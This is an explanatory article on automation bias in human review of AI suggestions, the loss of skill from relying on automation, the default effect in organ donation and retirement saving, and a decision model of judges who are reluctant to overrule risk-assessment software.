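# Relying on AI suggestions: default options, loss of skill, and whether people can still overrule the machine

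## What does it mean for a person to review an AI's suggestion?

In human review of AI suggestions, a computer system proposes a decision and a person accepts or overturns it. Hospitals, courts, welfare offices and companies all use some form of it. The software proposes a diagnosis, a risk score for a defendant or a shortlist of job applicants, and a person with authority over the case makes the final decision. This is usually called having a "human in the loop", meaning that somebody must or may look at the system's output before or after it takes effect. The reason for it is that machines make mistakes, and a person who knows the work should catch some of them.

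When radiologists read a mammogram, they assign it a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious the image looks. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists do this for 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy also fell, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

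Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence oneself. The size of the drop doesn't carry over to a working clinic. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the suggestions did not come from a real AI, systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than twelve in forty, and the answers did not affect any patient's care. The percentages also don't show how well the same radiologists would have graded those twelve mammograms without a suggestion.

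### The right, the ability and the willingness to overrule

The radiologists had the right to enter a different category, but for many of them that wasn't enough. A reviewer also needs the ability to see that a suggestion is wrong and the willingness to act on that judgment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly lists authority, skill and willingness as separate parts of a person's capability to intervene.

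The rules may give a reviewer the right to overrule an AI's suggestion without giving her any real power to do so. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call choices that only seem to change anything "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or objecting in a workplace where nobody acts on the reviewer's objections. Her ability to overrule the system also depends on what she knows about the case, about the system and its likely failures, and about what will happen if she steps in.

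A reviewer also has to be willing to overrule the AI, which is less obvious than needing the authority and knowledge to do so. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may accept a suggestion she believes is wrong if she has to file a report after each override and doubts that she can explain herself well. Fatigue and boredom can also make reviewers less willing to intervene. Reviewers need good intentions too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overturns its high rankings of applicants of colour. He has the authority, may well know exactly what he is doing, and is eager to act, but he makes the decisions worse.

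The mammography figures don't show whether readers who entered the wrong category failed to notice that the suggestion was wrong, or noticed but trusted the supposed AI over their own judgment. More training in reading mammograms would help the first group but might do little for the second.

### When the review takes place

Reviewers also differ in when they get their say. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten levels of automation, from full human control to a computer that acts alone, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reprints the list in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Three of its levels cover most of what people now mean by review. Under approval, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person agrees. Under veto, it goes ahead unless the person stops it within a set time. In the remaining arrangement it acts and then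 informs the person, who can only check afterwards. (Shneiderman himself finds the list "mind-limiting", because it treats control and automation as a trade-off when a good design can have plenty of both.)

If a busy reviewer does nothing, an AI's suggestion takes effect when she can only veto it, but not when she must approve it. A veto therefore makes the suggestion the default, and people tend to keep defaults. A veto can also become a pseudo-option if the chance to intervene lasts only a split second, because the reviewer may not manage to press the button in time.

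Checking afterwards comes too late for a patient whose treatment has already begun, but it can reveal patterns that nobody sees one case at a time. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis. An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospitalisations eventually found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians who saw the alerts one patient at a time could not have noticed this. Gaube and colleagues therefore want several layers of oversight, with a radiologist correcting each patient's report while other staff watch for drift in the system's performance over many patients.

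How an AI affects the person reviewing its output also depends on where it is used in the workflow. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three uses of AI in breast screening: replacing one of the two radiologists who would otherwise read each image, sorting examinations by how likely they are to contain cancer, and advising the radiologist before she decides. The radiologist interacts with the AI most when it advises her. But sorting can affect her too, even without a suggestion about a particular woman, because a list with more cancers than usual may shift her threshold without her noticing.

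### Four outcomes, and why the acceptance rate hides them

A suggestion is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts it or overturns it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overturns |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | Correct decision | Reviewer introduces an error |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | Error goes through | Reviewer corrects the error |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both can do harm. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to preventable deaths. Researchers call the rejection of algorithmic advice that is more accurate than a person's own judgement algorithm aversion.

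The table should also include missing warnings, since a system that flags nothing has in effect suggested that nothing is there. Acting on a wrong suggestion is a commission error, and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it is an omission error. A reviewer who checks only what the system flags will never notice her omission errors.

The rate at which reviewers accept an AI's suggestions is the easiest thing to measure, but it reveals little about how well they review. Studies of reliance typically use this rate, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), and an employer can read it straight off a log. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people follow it in 66.7% of cases. In 300 such cases, the AI makes 200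 correct suggestions and 100 wrong ones, and the reviewer overturns 100. If those are the 100 wrong ones, every final decision is correct. If all 100 are correct suggestions, only 100 final decisions are correct. With the same acceptance rate, accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%.

To judge how well a person reviews an AI's suggestions, someone has to establish the right answer in each case and check whether the suggestions the reviewer overrode were the wrong ones. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough, because a high rate might mean a careless reviewer or a very good system, and a low rate might mean a vigilant reviewer or a stubborn one.

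### The break-even rule

Algebra shows how accurate the overrides have to be. Suppose an AI advises on a decision with two options, such as whether to call a woman back for more tests, and errs with probability *e*. The reviewer overturns a share *d* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct suggestions. Because there are only two options, every override either corrects an error or introduces one.

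Without review, accuracy is 1 − *e*. With review it is

(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*·*d*

where the first term counts the correct suggestions that survive and the second counts the errors that the reviewer fixes. Subtract the accuracy without review and *e*·*d* − (1 − *e*)·*f* is left over. So review raises accuracy only if

*e*·*d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

A reviewer can catch many of an AI's errors and still lower overall accuracy. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of those errors but wrongly overturns 5% of the 900 correct suggestions will fix 40 errors and introduce 45. Accuracy then falls from 90% to 89.5%.

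A reviewer who overturns 85 of an AI's 1,000 suggestions has an acceptance rate of 91.5%, whichever suggestions she overturns. If the AI was right 90% of the time, her overrides could raise accuracy to 98.5% by correcting 85 errors or lower it to 81.5% by replacing 85 correct suggestions.

Dividing through turns the condition into *d*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*, so the more accurate the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong suggestion as a right one, and the reviewer in the example is only eight times as likely. At an error rate of 1%, the ratio must exceed 99. Even a reviewer who caught every error would then have to leave about 99% of the correct suggestions alone. The reviewer in the example would fix 4 errors in 1,000 cases and introduce about 50.

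The mammography experiment can serve as a rough illustration if *d* counts only the wrong suggestions that a reader replaced with the correct category. Twelve of the forty suggestions were wrong, so *e* is 30% and the suggestions alone were 70% accurate. At the average rates that Dratsch and colleagues report, inexperienced readers would be about 62% accurate overall, worse than the suggestions they were reviewing. Very experienced readers would be about 71% accurate, a gain too small to rely on. An error rate as high as 30% also makes it easier for reviewers to improve on the suggestions. If only one suggestion in ten had been wrong and the very experienced readers had kept the same two rates, they would have been about 79% accurate, compared with 90% for the software. Some of this gap may be ordinary disagreement between radiologists over neighbouring categories, so these figures should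 not be taken as a judgement on mammography.

The rule counts every mistake the same, which is often wrong. If correcting an error does twice as much good as introducing one does harm, the reviewer with 40 corrections and 45 new errors does much more good than harm. Organisations may also want a person in place for reasons other than average accuracy, such as taking over when the system breaks down. Still, the rule shows why it is a mistake, though a very common one, to infer that a reviewer who catches errors must be making decisions better.

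### Where the problem comes from

The worry is older than present-day AI. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about the people who watch over automated industrial plants, starts from a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which is usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

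Both duties require skills that operators no longer practice in the new job. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again. A beginner is poorly prepared to take over, because something has probably already gone wrong by then.

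Mental skills also fade without use. People retrieve knowledge efficiently if they use it often, and they develop it by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Research on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this because, as Bainbridge remarked, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse problem is that operators are asked to check the computer's work even though the plant's owners installed it because it does the job better than they do. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", since people whose judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions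 have no clear basis for choosing which of the computer's decisions to accept.

Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The break-even rule leads to a similar conclusion. As *e* falls, the reviewer has to distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones more accurately, but has fewer wrong ones to learn from.

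Bainbridge made an argument but did not measure any particular operator's loss of skill. The comparison she cites is between experienced and inexperienced operators, and it doesn't follow experienced people as their skill fades. A radiologist is also better placed than someone taking over a runaway chemical process, because she can usually spend a few minutes looking at the image the software analyzed. The problem Bainbridge described carries over to AI suggestions, but its size has to be estimated from newer studies.

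### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and leaning on the aid

Those newer studies commonly measure unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the AI.

Deskilling is a fall in the unassisted performance of someone who already had the skill, like Bainbridge's former manual operators. To detect it, researchers have to measure the same people before and after a period of working with the system, and rule out other reasons for the change. Learners may instead fail to acquire the skill. A trainee radiologist who always sees the suggested category first may never learn to read images as well as her teachers do. Because she hasn't lost any skill, a before-and-after test won't reveal the problem, and researchers have to compare trainees like her with others who learned without the suggestions.

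Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid, such as writing down a phone number or letting software count the lesions in a scan. It frees attention for other things and need not harm anyone. Whether it leads to deskilling depends on which skills the person stops practising and whether they will need them later.

A person is cognitively dependent on an aid if they decide markedly worse, or give up sooner, when it is taken away. This can happen even when the underlying skill is intact. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system doesn't have that feel for the plant and has to act on minimal information, even if he is still skilled.

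Many researchers suspect that deference and loss of skill reinforce each other. A reviewer who accepts nearly every suggestion works through fewer cases on her own. With less practice, she finds it harder to tell wrong suggestions from right ones, and once she trusts her own judgement less, she has more reason to accept the next suggestion. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, lists "cumulative cognitive deskilling" among the causes of poor results from human–AI teams. That is somewhat premature, because Sánchez finds that the evidence for harm from relying on AI comes from single or design-limited studies, which can't show how large or how lasting the effects are.

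People don't always come to defer to machines. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

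## Why do people keep the option that is already selected?

A default is the option that takes effect, or stays selected, if a person does nothing, such as the ringtone on a new phone or the preset contribution in some pension schemes. People choose an option more often when it is the default, which researchers call the default effect. They have documented it in choices about insurance, green electricity, medical tests and online privacy, but the best-known examples are organ donation and retirement saving.

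### Organ donation

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Some read that residents were not organ donors unless they signed up, and 42% of them chose to be donors. Others read that residents were donors unless they objected, and 82% of them stayed donors, although people in both groups could switch with a single mouse click.

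Another group had to answer without any default, and 79% chose to donate. Making donation the default therefore hardly raised consent above that level. Nearly all of the gap between the two defaults came from the non-donor default, which seems to have kept about half of the willing people from signing up.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared real consent rates across Europe. In Germany, where people had to sign up, 12% counted as donors, compared with 99.98% in Austria, where they had to object. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, complains that even eminent researchers misread this comparison. The Austrian figure includes everybody who had not objected, even people who had never thought about it, so it is a poor measure of how many Austrians want to donate.

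Defaults change actual organ donations much less than they change consent rates. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that donation rates were about 16% higher in countries that presume consent, after adjusting for differences such as transplant facilities, education and religion. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019) lists 21 studies in which consent, donation or transplantation was higher under presumed consent, one in which it was lower and four with no clear difference. Several of the 21 lack statistical controls. The study that found a decrease was in Chile, where donations from the dead fell by 29% and more families refused after the country switched to presumed consent in 2010. It covered only two years after the switch and didn't account for other trends in donation.

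A default may achieve little when people still have to do something afterwards. In a British experiment with 4,005 adults, a pre-ticked box raised the number who agreed to visit the donor registration site by about half, but fewer than 1% of all participants completed their registration.

### Retirement saving

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) examines a large American health care and insurance company that changed how its staff joined the 401(k), a workplace retirement account. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up, decide how much of their pay to save and divide the money among nine funds. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they declined. It saved 3% of their pay and invested it all in a money market fund, a cautious choice for retirement. Employees could change any of this at any time.

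Among employees with 3 to 15 months of service, 37% of those hired in the year before the change had joined the plan, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after it. The company didn't assign employees at random, but the two groups were broadly similar. It also abolished a one-year waiting period on the same day, so Madrian and Shea checked whether that could explain the rise. They compared two groups of earlier employees, only one of which had to wait a full year, and found almost identical participation (48.7% and 49.4%).

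Of the employees hired after the change, 61% contributed exactly 3%, all of it to the money market fund. Only 1% of earlier employees had picked that combination. The default probably also lowered some people's savings, since Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway at a different rate, and most earlier participants had chosen 6% or more.

Automatically enrolled participants moved away from the default slowly. The share who kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months. Anecdotal evidence from other companies is similar. Two years after one company introduced automatic enrolment, 80% of employees still contributed at the default rate.

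### Saving effort

The simplest explanation is that keeping the default takes less effort. To switch, a person has to work out which option she wants and then fill in a form or click a button.

Researchers can test the physical part by making it almost free to switch. Johnson and Goldstein's participants needed only one click, and the default still moved consent by 40 percentage points. Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024), in *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, went further. They had 165 online participants choose between two options, one of them preselected, and disabled the button for continuing during the first two seconds, so that keeping the default saved very little time. At the start 90% kept it anyway. (They knew nothing about the options except which one the experimenters recommended, so they had a good reason to follow it.)

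The effort of thinking about a choice is harder to remove, but the savings data allow a rough test of whether it matters. Deciding whether to stay in the plan is fairly simple once the company has fixed a rate and a fund, but deciding how much to save, and in which of nine funds, is complicated. If people keep defaults because they put off complicated decisions, they should leave the plan early or not at all, but change their rate and fund gradually. Madrian and Shea found this pattern. About 15% opted out in the first month, and participation then stayed roughly constant, while the share who had chosen their own rate or fund rose from 7% to 37% over 15 months.

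In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) looked for the same causes across 58 results from the literature. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design would have triggered each cause. Ease made no difference to the size of the effect, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch, so this isn't strong evidence against ease as a cause. Governments vary the difficulty of switching far more. Chile, for example, at one point stopped letting people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and required a notarised statement instead.

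### Reading the default as advice

People may also think that whoever set the default was recommending it. A new employee might reasonably assume that her company chose 3% and a money market fund because they suit most people.

Studying people who know the default but weren't assigned it helps separate its effect as advice from the effort it saves. The company never automatically enrolled employees hired before April 1998, so they had to choose a fund when they joined the plan. Among these employees, those who joined after automatic enrolment began for new hires chose the money market fund, the new default, much more often than those who had joined before. They had no default to keep, so choosing that fund couldn't have saved them effort. Madrian and Shea conclude that at least some of them took the new default as investment advice. People who wait to join a savings plan may be more cautious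 than those who join early, which could explain part of the difference.

The advice explanation also predicts that a default should work less well when people distrust whoever set it. Effort alone would not predict this, because switching takes the same effort either way. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which distrust did weaken defaults, and in their own analysis, defaults had larger effects when the study's design made them look like a recommendation. Steffel and colleagues mention a possible real-world case. When the Netherlands adopted presumed consent for organ donation, many registered donors changed their status to non-donor, perhaps because they resented what they saw as an imposition.

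### Treating the default as a starting point

People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. If someone judges alternatives against the default, the drawbacks of switching will weigh more heavily than the benefits. For example, an employee whose company enrolled her in a pension plan sees leaving it as losing part of her pension, while one who must enrol herself sees joining as losing part of her pay.

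The cleanest test would change only the starting point. Jachimowicz and colleagues describe a study in which experimenters arbitrarily labelled one policy as the status quo, and people then found that policy more attractive. The label didn't make the policy easier to choose, but it may have suggested that somebody approved of it.

Even the longest-serving employees participated in the savings plan less than the new employees the company had just enrolled. If procrastination alone had kept the earlier employees out, those with many years of service should eventually have caught up. Madrian and Shea read this as some evidence that people value the plan more once they are in it, though they still think procrastination was the main cause. Jachimowicz and colleagues also found larger default effects where the default looked like the status quo, but that result became borderline when they used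 a stricter statistical method.

### Valuing the default more

These explanations don't cover what happens in the seconds before someone decides. If a default is a mental shortcut, people should decide faster when there is one. LSE's *How app defaults nudge everyday choices* (2025) describes a test of this by Nicolette Sullivan, who studies consumer choice at the London School of Economics, and her colleagues. Participants chose between two simple options, such as a healthy and an indulgent snack, or gift cards for a practical and a frivolous purchase. The researchers gave each person a goal, set different defaults or none, and tracked their eye movements.

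People took longer to decide when there was a default. The researchers fitted a computational model to the choices and found that participants gave the preselected option extra value but still weighed both options. Sullivan calls this extra value a "golden halo". It didn't always determine the choice, and a healthy default had much less effect on people who were craving a treat.

This makes it harder to believe that people keep defaults only to avoid thinking, at least when they are paying attention to a small choice in a laboratory. It is less clear that the halo differs from loss aversion. With two options, a bonus for the default and a penalty for giving it up lead to the same choice, so counting choices can't distinguish them. The slower decisions don't contradict the savings data, because someone choosing a snack has to decide now, while an employee can put off her pension decision for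 another month.

### How large the effect is

When Jachimowicz and colleagues combined their 58 results, which covered 73,675 participants, the average effect was *d* = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. The *d* is the difference between two groups measured in standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices they used a version that compares two percentages:

*d* = 2·arcsin(√*p*₁) − 2·arcsin(√*p*₂)

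where *p*₁ is the share who choose an option when it is the default and *p*₂ the share who choose it when they have to ask for it. A *d* of 0.68 is the distance between one person in three and two people in three. In the studies with yes-or-no choices, the average difference was about 27 percentage points. By the same formula Johnson and Goldstein's experiment comes out at 0.86 and automatic enrolment at 1.07, so the examples that everybody cites are larger than the typical one.

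These figures come from comparing two opposite defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues left out studies that compared a default only with a free choice. The difference between a default and no default may be much smaller, as it was in 2003 for the people who started as donors.

The results also vary widely. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated that chance differences between samples account for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults worked better in consumer purchases and worse in environmental choices, but most of the variation remained after they accounted for this. The effect of any particular default could therefore be far from 0.68.

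### The dispute over publication bias

The average could also be too high if researchers publish studies that show an effect and shelve those that don't. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) ran into this problem on a larger scale. It pooled 447 effects of nudges, which, like defaults, change how a choice is presented but leave every option open, and found an average of *d* = 0.43. Most of the studies reported a positive effect, often a statistically significant one, as Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes.

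Maier, Bartos and colleagues (2022) replied that the most important result in Mertens and colleagues' paper was the "moderate publication bias" it reported. After correcting for that bias in the way they considered appropriate, Maier and colleagues found no remaining evidence that nudges are effective.

That verdict is about nudges as a group, which range from nutrition labels to messages that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. The average effect across such different nudges can be close to zero even if one type works well. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, makes a related criticism of the original analysis and treats it as typical of the problems with averaging unlike studies. Some critics who see no reason to expect large, consistent effects from nudges in general make an exception for defaults.

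Jachimowicz and colleagues checked defaults separately for publication bias, using a method called trim-and-fill, which plots each result against its precision. Without publication bias, the less precise results should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If one side has too few, the method estimates how many are missing and adds them. It added eight large results, which raised the average to 0.80, although one would expect the missing results in nudge studies to be small or negative.

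The 0.80 figure is not a reliable estimate of the true one. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that the plot is uneven because researchers may not bother to report another demonstration of an effect they already think is strong. But a plot can also be uneven because the studies measured different things, as these clearly did, and Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution for that reason. The check did find that their data don't have the usual pattern of publication bias.

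The evidence for the default effect also doesn't depend entirely on averages. Madrian and Shea used records of a whole company's employees and found a rise from 37% to 86%, which no plausible number of unpublished studies could reduce to zero. Roth and colleagues registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide disappointing results. So the default effect almost certainly remains after the correction, but its average size is uncertain, and 0.68 may well be too high for an ordinary case.

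### Defaults that backfired

Both of the negative results in the 2019 analysis came from preventive medicine. In one study, giving patients a preset colonoscopy appointment reduced the share who turned up. In the other, researchers asked parents whether they would let their sons have the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that can cause cancer, at school. Fewer parents agreed when consent was the default. (The question was hypothetical.)

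The original researchers explained each result separately. A patient with a preset appointment can treat it as the clinic's arrangement and attend if she happens to be free, whereas a patient who books one has made a commitment. Parents may have rejected the vaccine default to show that they objected to schools requiring the vaccine.

Roth and colleagues noticed other similarities between the two cases. Both defaults protected people against something unlikely and required them to do something unpleasant later, and most people would have had similar medical appointments before. The researchers suspected that this experience caused the reversal. Someone who has gone to several check-ups and learned each time that nothing was wrong remembers the trouble but no benefit.

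### What experience does

Roth and colleagues had people make the same kind of choice 100 times. In their first experiment, 180 online participants saw two keys in each round, one marked as the recommended default for most users. The keys' positions changed at random, so the mark was the only clue. After every choice, participants saw what both keys had paid.

For about half of the participants, the default always earned 0.1 points more than the other key. For the rest, the default worked like insurance. The other key earned 1 point more in 90% of rounds but 10 points less in the remaining 10%, so it was worse by 0.1 points on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1). Participants in both groups would therefore have earned the most points on average by always taking the default.

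People's choices depended on the kind of default they were given. In the first experiment, people whose default was always better chose it in 88% of rounds. Those whose default worked like insurance chose it in 36%, less than the 50% they would have reached by ignoring the recommendation. In the second experiment, where the default was preselected and participants had to change it, the rates were 89% and 33%. Most of the change happened quickly. In that experiment, 90% of participants kept the default at first, but by the third round only 38% of those whose default worked like insurance did.

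Roth and colleagues explain this by assuming that people rely on a few similar experiences rather than on everything they have seen. Suppose someone recalls five earlier rounds at random and picks whatever did better in them. The chance that none of the five includes the rare loss is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In those cases the default looks like a mistake, so she rejects it. She would keep it only 41% of the time, not far from what the participants did.

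Participants who reacted most strongly to the latest result were no more likely than others to abandon the default, so a few impatient people don't explain the pattern. Those who accepted the default in the first two rounds were somewhat more likely to accept it in the last twenty.

The reversal probably needs particular conditions. Participants could tell from the mark which key was safer, but they also used it to tell which key usually paid more. If the safe key had always been on the same side, they could have learned which key usually paid more without the mark. For that case, the researchers' model predicts a small ordinary default effect even after 100 rounds (46% against 40%), but they did not test this in an experiment.

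### Experts who make the same choice every day

The participants in these studies were mostly employees, students and people recruited online, so applying the results to a doctor or a loan officer is partly guesswork. Defaults seem to have less effect on people with firm opinions. Sullivan's participants resisted the default when they had a conflicting goal, and the groups of employees who had been most eager to save before automatic enrolment were also the most likely to move away from its 3% savings rate and money market fund. Experts are therefore probably less likely to keep a bad default when a case is clear to them, but they may still accept it when they are unsure. Effort could matter more for them than for a new employee, who has to change her savings rate only once, because a clerk who handles sixty files a day has to find time for every departure from the default.

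Experience won't reliably correct the rest. Roth and colleagues' participants saw at once what the rejected option would have paid, but a doctor who keeps a preset dose never finds out what a different dose would have done. She may therefore keep her first habit for longer. Even when she gets feedback, she may learn the wrong lesson. If a hospital orders a follow-up test by default and it nearly always comes back normal, experienced staff are likely to start cancelling it, even if the rare abnormal results make routine testing worthwhile.

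The same reasoning applies in reverse to a default that is usually right and occasionally disastrous, whether a committee or software chose it. Suppose it is wrong in one case in twenty. Someone who relies on five remembered cases will recall no error about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77) and will then keep accepting the default, even if the errors are so harmful that she should always reject it. Roth and colleagues did not test a default that itself carried the rare loss, but their account predicts that experience would make people trust it too much.

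## Does an AI suggestion work as a default?

An AI suggestion is not always a default in the strict sense. When a court officer phones a judge to say that the software recommends releasing a defendant, nobody has preselected an option, and nothing happens until the judge decides. But she may still treat the recommendation as the choice she doesn't have to justify, much as the new employees treated the 3% savings rate.

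The recommendation can influence the judge in two ways. It informs her, because the software may reflect patterns in thousands of past cases that she has never seen. It can also make disagreeing riskier for her, because if she releases a man whom the software recommended detaining and he commits a crime, people will ask why she ignored the warning. Both effects make her follow the recommendation more often, but only the risk of blame makes it resemble a default. She will make better decisions on average if she uses the information sensibly, but fear of blame may lead her to set aside what she learned in the courtroom.

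### A model of costly disagreement

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) puts both effects into one mathematical model. Its running example is a judge who must release or detain a defendant before trial. A released defendant either behaves, meaning that he comes to court and commits no new crime, or misbehaves. The model assigns a loss of *a* to detaining a defendant who would have behaved, and a loss of *b* to releasing one who misbehaves. The judge and the software each have information the other lacks, hers from the courtroom and the software's from past cases. The software recommends release or detention, and the judge then decides.

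The judge and the software's designer agree on *a* and *b*. But the judge also pays a personal cost *k* if she overrides the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. She pays nothing extra if her override turns out to be right. (The cost can differ between the two kinds of override, but one *k* is enough to show how the model works.)

Let *p* be the judge's probability, after hearing the recommendation, that the defendant will misbehave. Without the extra loss *k*, releasing him has an expected loss of *p*·*b* and detaining him has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)·*a*. These are equal when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), so she should detain him if *p* is above that threshold. If the software recommends release, the expected loss from detaining him rises to (1 − *p*)·(*a* + *k*), which raises the threshold. If it recommends detention, the expected loss from releasing him rises to *p*·(*b* + *k*), which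 lowers the threshold.

| The software recommends | The judge detains if *p* is above | With *a* = *b* = 1 and *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *a*/(*a* + *b*) | 0.5 |
| Release | (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *k*) | 0.6 |
| Detention | *a*/(*a* + *b* + *k*) | 0.4 |

Suppose the software recommends detention, and the judge, having considered that, puts the probability of misbehaviour, *p*, at 0.45. Her expected loss is 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.675 if she releases the defendant and 0.55 if she detains him, so she detains him. Releasing him would have been better for everyone else, because the extra 0.5 falls only on her, and without it the expected loss is 0.45 for release and 0.55 for detention. If she had reached the same 0.45 after a release recommendation, she would have released him. Whenever *p* ends up between 0.4 and 0.6, she follows the recommendation, whichever it is.

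The recommendation has already influenced *p*, the judge's estimate, so the software's information has been counted once, as it should be. The shift in the threshold is an additional effect that provides no information about the defendant.

### How much harm the extra cost does

In another of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the software each see a separate number between 0 and 1. The numbers are independent, every value is equally likely, and the defendant misbehaves whenever the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The software recommends detention if its number is above one half.

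If both kinds of error carry a penalty of 1, the judge deciding alone and the software are each wrong in 25% of cases. A judge who treats the recommendation purely as information is wrong in only 12.5%. With an extra penalty of 0.5 for errors she makes by going against the recommendation, her error rate rises only slightly, to 13%. With an extra penalty of 3, it rises to 17%. If the extra penalty grows without limit, she always follows the recommendation and is again wrong in 25% of cases.

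A moderate reluctance to disagree therefore does little damage when the software has about as much information as the judge. It does more damage in hard cases, because a judge who is certain of the answer isn't afraid of making an error. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that a recommendation can be worse than none if the software has much less information than the judge but she is very afraid to contradict it.

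They briefly consider a judge who faces a burden for every override, right or wrong, such as having to file a report. She may then follow a recommendation even when she is sure it is a mistake, which happens in the example once filing the report is worse for her than the mistake.

### Where the cost comes from

Some of the pressure to follow a suggestion comes from institutions. A doctor facing a malpractice suit has to show that she kept to accepted practice, which is harder if she went against a recommendation. A manager can explain a bad hire more easily if the screening software recommended the candidate. The consequences of a mistake are often uneven. A judge who releases a dangerous man may read about it in the newspaper, but she rarely finds out that she detained a harmless one, because nobody can see what he would have done if released.

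Loss aversion can produce the same extra cost even if no institution imposes it. If the judge takes the recommendation as her starting point and weighs losses from it λ times as heavily as gains, she behaves as if *k* were (λ − 1) times the ordinary cost of the error. An extra cost of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of 1.5. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the thresholds move to one third and two thirds.

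A court or hospital that wants to make it easier for staff to overrule an AI suggestion can stop auditing overrides more strictly than other decisions, but it can't remove their loss aversion by making a rule.

### Designing or withholding the recommendation

McLaughlin and Spiess show that the best advice is generally not what the software would do if it decided alone, even for a judge who doesn't mind disagreeing with it. Suppose that in the example with two numbers a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention. Software deciding alone should then detain everyone whose risk it estimates at above 25%. As an adviser, it should recommend detention only above 50%, because splitting the cases evenly gives the judge the most information, and she can allow for the difference in harm herself.

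If judges are reluctant to overrule detention recommendations, the software should recommend detention even less often, so that this reluctance distorts fewer decisions. Judges will then be slightly more cautious about release recommendations, since these now cover riskier people, but the overall result is better.

The software can also give a neutral answer. Three possible answers give the judge more information than two, and she can't contradict a neutral one. If disagreeing with the software puts no extra burden on her, the best design in the example gives each answer to a third of defendants and lowers her error rate from 12.5% to about 8.3%. The gain is larger when disagreeing does burden her. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that some design with a neutral answer is always at least as good as the judge alone and the software alone. Other researchers have already trained a sepsis model to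 answer "I don't know".

Often the software shows a risk score instead of a recommendation, but a doctor may read a high score as advice to order a test. The designer can withhold middling scores. This can help because a score slightly above the middle tells the doctor little but still makes one option harder to defend, though it would only hurt a doctor who used the scores perfectly. It works only if the doctor treats a missing score as neutral. If she suspects that the software withholds scores in dangerous cases, a missing score also acts as a recommendation.

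The model assumes that the judge understands how the software chooses its recommendations and that she and the designer agree on how bad each error is. If they disagree, a recommendation that is hard to overrule may do some good. A judge who jails more people than lawmakers intended might decide better if she felt some pressure to release more of them.

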